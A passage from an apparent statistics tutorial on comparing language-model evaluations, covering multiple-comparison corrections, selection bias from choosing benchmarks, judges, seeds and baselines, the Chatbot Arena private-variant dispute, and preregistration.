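A real difference adds to this. If the ensemble policy's true margin were 2 points on every evaluation, the best of ten would be about 4.7 points. If the reported 4.0 points are the best of ten, the implied true margin is only about 1.3 points. The average of all ten margins would be a much better estimate, because it involves no selection and its standard error is only 0.56 points.

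### Correlated evaluations

Results from different evaluations are often correlated. Each evaluation's noise can then be split into a part that all ten share and a part of its own. If every pair of results has correlation r, the standard deviation of the separate part is √(1 − r) times that of the total noise. The shared part raises or lowers all ten results together, so only the separate part affects how far the best result is ahead. The average lead of the best evaluation is therefore 2.7 × √(1 − r) points.

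| Correlation | At least one false positive | Average number when there is at least one | Average lead of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.2 | 2.7 points |
| 0.5 | 29% | 1.7 | 1.9 points |
| 0.9 | 13% | 3.9 | 0.9 points |
| 1 | 5% | 10 | 0 points |

The expected number of false positives among ten tests is 0.5 in every row, but correlation makes it less likely that any occur and more likely that several occur together. Several significant benchmarks are therefore weaker evidence of a real difference when the results are correlated.

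How strongly the ten evaluations are correlated depends on the claim. If the claim is about these two checkpoints, evaluations with separate prompts are nearly independent, but two judges' scores of the same responses are correlated. If the claim is about the two training methods, all ten evaluations are correlated because they depend on the same two training runs. Even ten significant results could then come from one random seed that happened to produce an unusually good checkpoint.

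### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose the team publishes all ten results, and the 54.0% is only the fourth strongest. The ensemble policy is ahead in the six evaluations with the smallest p-values. The last three columns give the cut-offs for three standard corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
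| 2 | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.022 (running example) | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.38 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six results are significant.

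The **Bonferroni correction** divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/10 = 0.005. Only the first result passes. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so ten tests at 0.005 keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated.

**Holm's method** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here the first two are below their thresholds. The third, 0.012, is above 0.05/8 (0.0063), so neither it nor any later result is significant.

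Holm's cut-offs are looser than Bonferroni's, but they also keep the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. Suppose m of the ten evaluations have no true difference. At most 10 − m real differences can come before the first false positive, so that false positive must have passed a cut-off of 0.05/m or lower. Each of the m evaluations has at most a 0.05/m chance of doing so, so the chance that any of them does is at most 5%.

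**Benjamini-Hochberg** starts from the largest p-value. It finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 0.05 × i/10, and that result and all those with smaller p-values are significant. The sixth p-value, 0.041, misses its cut-off of 0.030, but the fifth, 0.024, meets its cut-off of 0.025, so the first five results are significant. They include the running example, although its p-value of 0.022 misses its own cut-off of 0.020.

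This procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. If none of the ten evaluations had a true difference, about 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 p-values would fall below 0.025 by chance. Five did, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.25 / 5 = 5%. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively correlated ones, but not for every kind of correlation.

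### Which correction fits which claim

The running example's adjusted p-value is 0.22 under Bonferroni, 0.15 under Holm and 0.048 under Benjamini-Hochberg. The right correction depends on what the team wants to claim.

Anyone who publishes a list of benchmarks on which ensembles help and wants every entry to be right needs to control the family-wise error rate. Holm is the better choice because it never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni. Bonferroni is still useful for planning and for intervals. With it, the running example's interval would extend 2.81 standard errors to each side, from 49.1% to 59.0%.

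Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team that is screening for benchmarks worth a second look and can accept a few false leads. Its 5% false discovery rate is an average over all the results it declares significant, so results near the cut-off are more likely to be false than those with the smallest p-values. In the running example, the p-value of 0.022 would not have been significant if the fifth p-value had been 0.026 instead of 0.024.

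A claim that ensembles help on all ten benchmarks needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because every test has to be significant. But each test needs high power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all ten will be significant only about 11% of the time.

### The price in prompts

With ten tests, Bonferroni raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. The number of prompts for 80% power grows by a factor of

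$$\frac{(2.81+0.84)^2}{(1.96+0.84)^2}\approx 1.7$$

Detecting a true win rate of 54% then takes about 2,080 prompts per evaluation instead of 1,230. With 805 prompts, power falls from 62% to about 29%, and the minimum detectable difference rises from 4.9 to 6.4 points. Each additional test increases the required number of prompts by less than the one before. The requirement is 1.9 times the original 1,230 prompts for 20 tests and 2.4 times for 100.

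### One test on an average

The team could instead decide in advance to average the ten margins and run a single test, which needs no correction for multiple comparisons. If each evaluation has its own 805 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.56 points and a minimum detectable difference of about 1.6 points. This test is much more sensitive than any of the ten individual tests if ensembles help by a similar amount on every evaluation.

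The test works badly when the effects differ across benchmarks. A gain of 5 points on five benchmarks and a loss of 5 on the others average to zero, so the test would miss that the ensemble writes better letters and worse code. Averaging also dilutes a gain on a single benchmark. If the ensemble is ahead by 6 points on one benchmark and level on the rest, the average margin is 0.6 points and the test detects it 19% of the time, while a Bonferroni-corrected test on that one benchmark would detect the gain 73% of the time.

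The average also depends on which benchmarks go into it. If three of the ten are variants of the same coding test, coding counts three times. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) addresses this problem, which is different from multiple testing. Its method gives less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions are similar to those of many others. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to a table of 354 model configurations, the configurations moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking under this method, compared with 1.95 under equal weights.

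The new weights made rankings more stable, but they did not predict results on unseen benchmarks significantly better than equal weights did. The advantage could also reverse when models had results on different subsets of the copies. Lin and Lin therefore recalculate the weights for each model from the benchmarks it has results on, which removed the reversal in their tests.

Averaging scores across tasks also leaves room for deliberate gaming. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of 24 tasks a developer would have to include in training to put a given model at the top of a leaderboard. The median was 13 tasks when the leaderboard averaged the scores, and 22 when it averaged the share of rival models beaten on each task. A large gain on one task can raise an average score a lot, but it can't raise the share of rivals beaten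 on that task above 100%.

### When the number of tests is unknown

All of these methods require a complete record of the tests. If a paper reports p = 0.022 and nothing else, the Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 0.044 for two tests, 0.066 for three and 0.22 for ten. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can't tell which applies. For Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg, the reader also needs the other p-values, because the cut-offs depend on them.

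Counting the tests that a team ran may not be enough. Suppose the team planned to try a second judge if the first gave a disappointing result, but stopped after the first because the result was significant. Its procedure had two chances to produce a false positive, even though it ran only one test.

A very small p-value is safer, since 0.00001 stays below 0.05 even after a Bonferroni correction for 4,000 tests. But a small p-value protects only against chance results. If the team picked the judge that most favors its policy, that judge's preference is real, and the p-value will be small even if the team tried only a few judges.

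Developers have a lot of room to choose which benchmark results they publish. Lin and Lin collected 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which cover only 10.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Most of the missing scores probably have innocent explanations, such as that the benchmark didn't exist yet or tests an unrelated skill. But we can't tell from these data which scores are missing because a developer ran the evaluation and left it out.

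### What a team can select

Selection can happen at any step of a comparison. Repeating the evaluation on new prompts corrects only some of it.

| What the team selects | Example | What happens on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Reports the best of ten | Lucky noise disappears; a real strength on that kind of prompt remains |
| Judge or its instructions | Reports the most favorable of three judges | The judge's preference remains |
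| Checkpoint | Picks the best of several saved states | A real advantage remains, but the rival may not have had the same choice |
| Training seed | Reports the best of five runs | The run's real advantage remains, but a new run would not share it |
| Baseline | Compares with a poorly tuned rival | The whole unfair advantage remains |
| Decoding settings | Tunes the temperature for one policy only | The advantage remains at those settings |

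If win rates vary between judges with a standard deviation of 2 points, reporting only the most favorable of three judges inflates the win rate by 1.7 points on average, even with unlimited prompts. If they vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, reporting only the best of five runs also inflates the win rate by about 1.7 points.

Ten benchmarks, three judges and four checkpoints allow 120 different win rates. If the policies were equally good and the win rates were independent, each based on 805 prompts, the highest would show a lead of about 4.5 points. In practice, the win rates would be correlated, so the lead would be smaller, but a margin of 4.0 points would not be remarkable.

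### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, where developers could test private variants of a model and did not have to publish the scores of those they didn't release. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about 2 million votes on 243 models. Between January and March 2025, they also scraped about 5,800 battles and recorded the anonymous models' answers about their identity. They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and ten to Google over the whole period. They found another 16 from Meta on a vision leaderboard. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

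Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model to show the effect of selection. The copies were rated 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The published intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each rating, so a gap of 17 is ordinary noise. Choosing the better of two such copies would raise the reported rating by about 6 points on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap has a p-value of about 0.03, so some of it may be real.

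They also simulated testing more variants, but report two different results: a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary of their findings, and about 50 points for 20 in the main text.

LMArena, which operates the Arena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that any developer may test private variants as capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also argues that the simulation drew ratings from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. It estimates that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each yields a gain of about 11 points.

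The smaller number is about right for identical variants. With 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 50 lies 2.25 standard errors above the average, or about 14 points. Ties would reduce this somewhat. A gain of 100 points from ten variants would require a standard deviation of 65 points, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants.

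The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, makes this distinction, arguing that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job and that only the gain from lucky noise is a bias. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model, since the released variant really is better. It is less convincing when the leaderboard compares developers. Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a developer whose models are weaker on average can outrank a stronger one by testing several variants when the stronger developer submits only one.

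LMArena also points out, correctly, that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap. This doesn't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest-scoring variant takes advantage of exactly this kind of noise. In an earlier reply, LMArena stressed that the Arena publishes only the score of the model a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this skips the main point, since a developer can test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

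### The best of 27 with a language-model judge

Messing estimated how much a developer could gain by reporting the best of 27 equally good variants. The expected gain, calculated as for the ten evaluations above, is the average maximum of 27 standard normal draws (about 2.0) times the standard deviation of the noise. To measure the noise, Messing resampled 4,676 Arena matches, with a median of 163 per model, then projected the results to 3,464 votes per model, the median when a model joins the live leaderboard.

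| Who judges | Gain with the sampled matches | Projected gain with 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45 points | 10 points |
| One language-model judge, one set of instructions | 56 points | 41 points |
| Average of three judges and five sets of instructions | 32 points | 7 points |

The 10 points projected for human votes are close to the operators' estimate. Messing describes the 56 points as inflation of Chatbot Arena scores, but that figure comes from a small sample judged by a language model.

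With one language-model judge, running more matches helps much less, because much of the noise comes from the choice of judge and instructions. A 41-point Elo difference corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, a larger margin than the running example's. But a developer can gain that much only by choosing the judge or its instructions, which a research team evaluating its own models can usually do. On a leaderboard that uses the same judge and instructions for everyone, developers can't choose them, although all the scores still depend on them.

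### Rankings after correction

*evalci*, the software library for comparing models, comes with an analysis of nine models' accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. The analysis compares all 36 pairs and applies Holm's correction. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) are not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

Unpaired tests on the published accuracies give uncorrected p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 for these three gaps, so all three would be significant without the correction. The case also shows how much less strict Holm can be than Bonferroni. The null hypotheses for the other 33 pairs are rejected first because their p-values are tiny, so Holm multiplies the smallest of the remaining three p-values by only 3, while Bonferroni would multiply it by 36.

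The three gaps may well be real. The models' answers to individual questions are not public, so *evalci* had to use an unpaired test. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, all three gaps would be significant in a paired test, even after Holm's correction. *evalci* therefore describes its count as an upper bound.

### Weak baselines

A weak baseline can produce an apparent gain without any multiple testing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes how Chandak and colleagues re-evaluated seven papers that claimed reinforcement learning had improved language models' reasoning. The improvements did not hold up, because the papers reported much lower scores for the original models than earlier sources had. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves certain equations faster than standard numerical methods,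 and found that 60 had understated the standard methods' performance.

Neither finding shows that anyone chose a weak baseline on purpose. Stoltz and colleagues point out that prompt wording, limits on response length or a program that misreads answers can all lower a baseline's score. A team is more likely to find and fix such problems when they affect its own model, because it looks at that model's results more often.

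The same thing can happen in win-rate comparisons. If the research team tried eight training settings for the ensemble policy and one for the single-model policy, part of the ensemble policy's margin would come from the extra tuning. A significance test can't detect this, because the tuned policy really produces better responses. The team has to give both methods the same number of attempts and select among them in the same way.

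### A test that found no significant gaming

A broader test found no significant sign that developers inflate their benchmark results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks to place models on a common capability scale. The study estimated each model's capability twice, first from nine benchmarks that at least one major developer had reported, then from ten that none had. If developers optimize for the benchmarks they publish, or publish only flattering results, the first estimate should be higher.

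It was higher by 0.12 units on average. Ho and colleagues then repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random and compared the two halves. Random divisions produced a gap this large 22% of the time on average, with a range of 10% to 37% depending on which benchmark anchored the scale.

The study doesn't report the test's power, but the p-value allows a rough estimate. If the random gaps are approximately normal, a p-value of 0.22 for a gap of 0.12 implies a standard error of 0.10 for a two-sided test and 0.16 for a one-sided one. The minimum detectable difference at 80% power is then between 0.27 and 0.39 units. The best models improve by about 0.55 units per year, so the test could reliably detect inflation only if it was worth at least six to eight months of progress. The ten most capable models in the study lie within about 0.2 units of each other, so the test could easily have missed inflation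 large enough to rearrange all ten.

The result is evidence against very large effects across the industry. It is weaker evidence about selective reporting in particular, because some of the scores come from Epoch AI's own evaluations, which developers can't withhold. It also doesn't cover the choice of judges, seeds or baselines in papers on preference tuning.

### A fixed list and full publication

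The simplest remedy is to write down the evaluations before running any of them. The team can name one as its main test, with the usual threshold of 0.05, and apply Holm's correction to the other nine if it wants to make claims about them. Alternatively, it can fix an order in advance, test each evaluation at 0.05, and stop at the first non-significant result. This keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% without stricter thresholds, but if an early test is not significant, the team can't make claims about any evaluation after it.

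Fixing the list of benchmarks in advance doesn't prevent selective reporting if the team already knows which benchmarks favor its method. A standard list shared by many teams reduces this problem, but it may omit the benchmark that matters most for a particular claim. For example, a team testing a remedy for reward overoptimization needs prompts on which overoptimization occurs.

Publishing every result lets readers apply whichever multiple-comparisons correction fits their question. Publishing the verdict on each prompt also lets them run paired tests, cluster related prompts and calculate the correlation between evaluations. Ten evaluations of 805 prompts each produce a file with 8,050 rows. However, readers can't check whether the published list of results is complete.

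A leaderboard can check for selective reporting because it runs the evaluations itself. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the scores of all variants, including private ones, and limit each developer to perhaps three at a time. The highest score among three equally good variants is on average 0.85 standard errors too high, compared with 2.0 among 27. But a limit on simultaneous variants does little if a developer can replace them every week, so publication matters more. LMArena's September policy (LMArena, 2025) restricts the leaderboard to generally available models.

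### New prompts and preregistration

A team that has already selected its best result can repeat that evaluation on prompts not used in the selection, so that the earlier luck doesn't inflate the new win rate. If the running example's 4.0-point margin was the best of ten and the true margin is 1.3 points, detecting that true margin with 80% power would take about 11,600 new prompts. Using half the existing prompts for selection and the other half for the final test requires no new prompts, but the final test would have only about 400 prompts and a minimum detectable difference of 7.0 points.

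New votes can also reduce selection bias on Chatbot Arena. LMArena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. This helps most if the rating uses only the new votes. If it combines them with 3,000 old ones, about 60% of the selection bias remains.

A favorable judge, a lucky training run or a weak baseline can still inflate the win rate on new prompts. To correct for these, the team needs human labels or other judges, new training runs, and equal tuning for both methods. Held-out prompts also become less useful with repeated use, because a team that tries ten policies on them and reports the best has selected on those prompts too.

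Preregistration fixes the whole analysis in advance. Before the evaluation, the team deposits a dated plan that lists the prompts, judge, instructions, checkpoints, baselines, decoding settings, number of training runs and statistical test. The team can still run exploratory analyses afterwards, but readers can tell which test was planned.

Because a language-model evaluation may take only an hour, a team could run it before writing the plan. A plan is more credible if it relies on something the team can't have seen, such as prompts that an outside group will release later. The team also has to publish the planned result even if it is disappointing. In the running example, a plan that named the 805-prompt comparison as the main test would justify using the unadjusted p-value of 0.022 for these two checkpoints and this judge.
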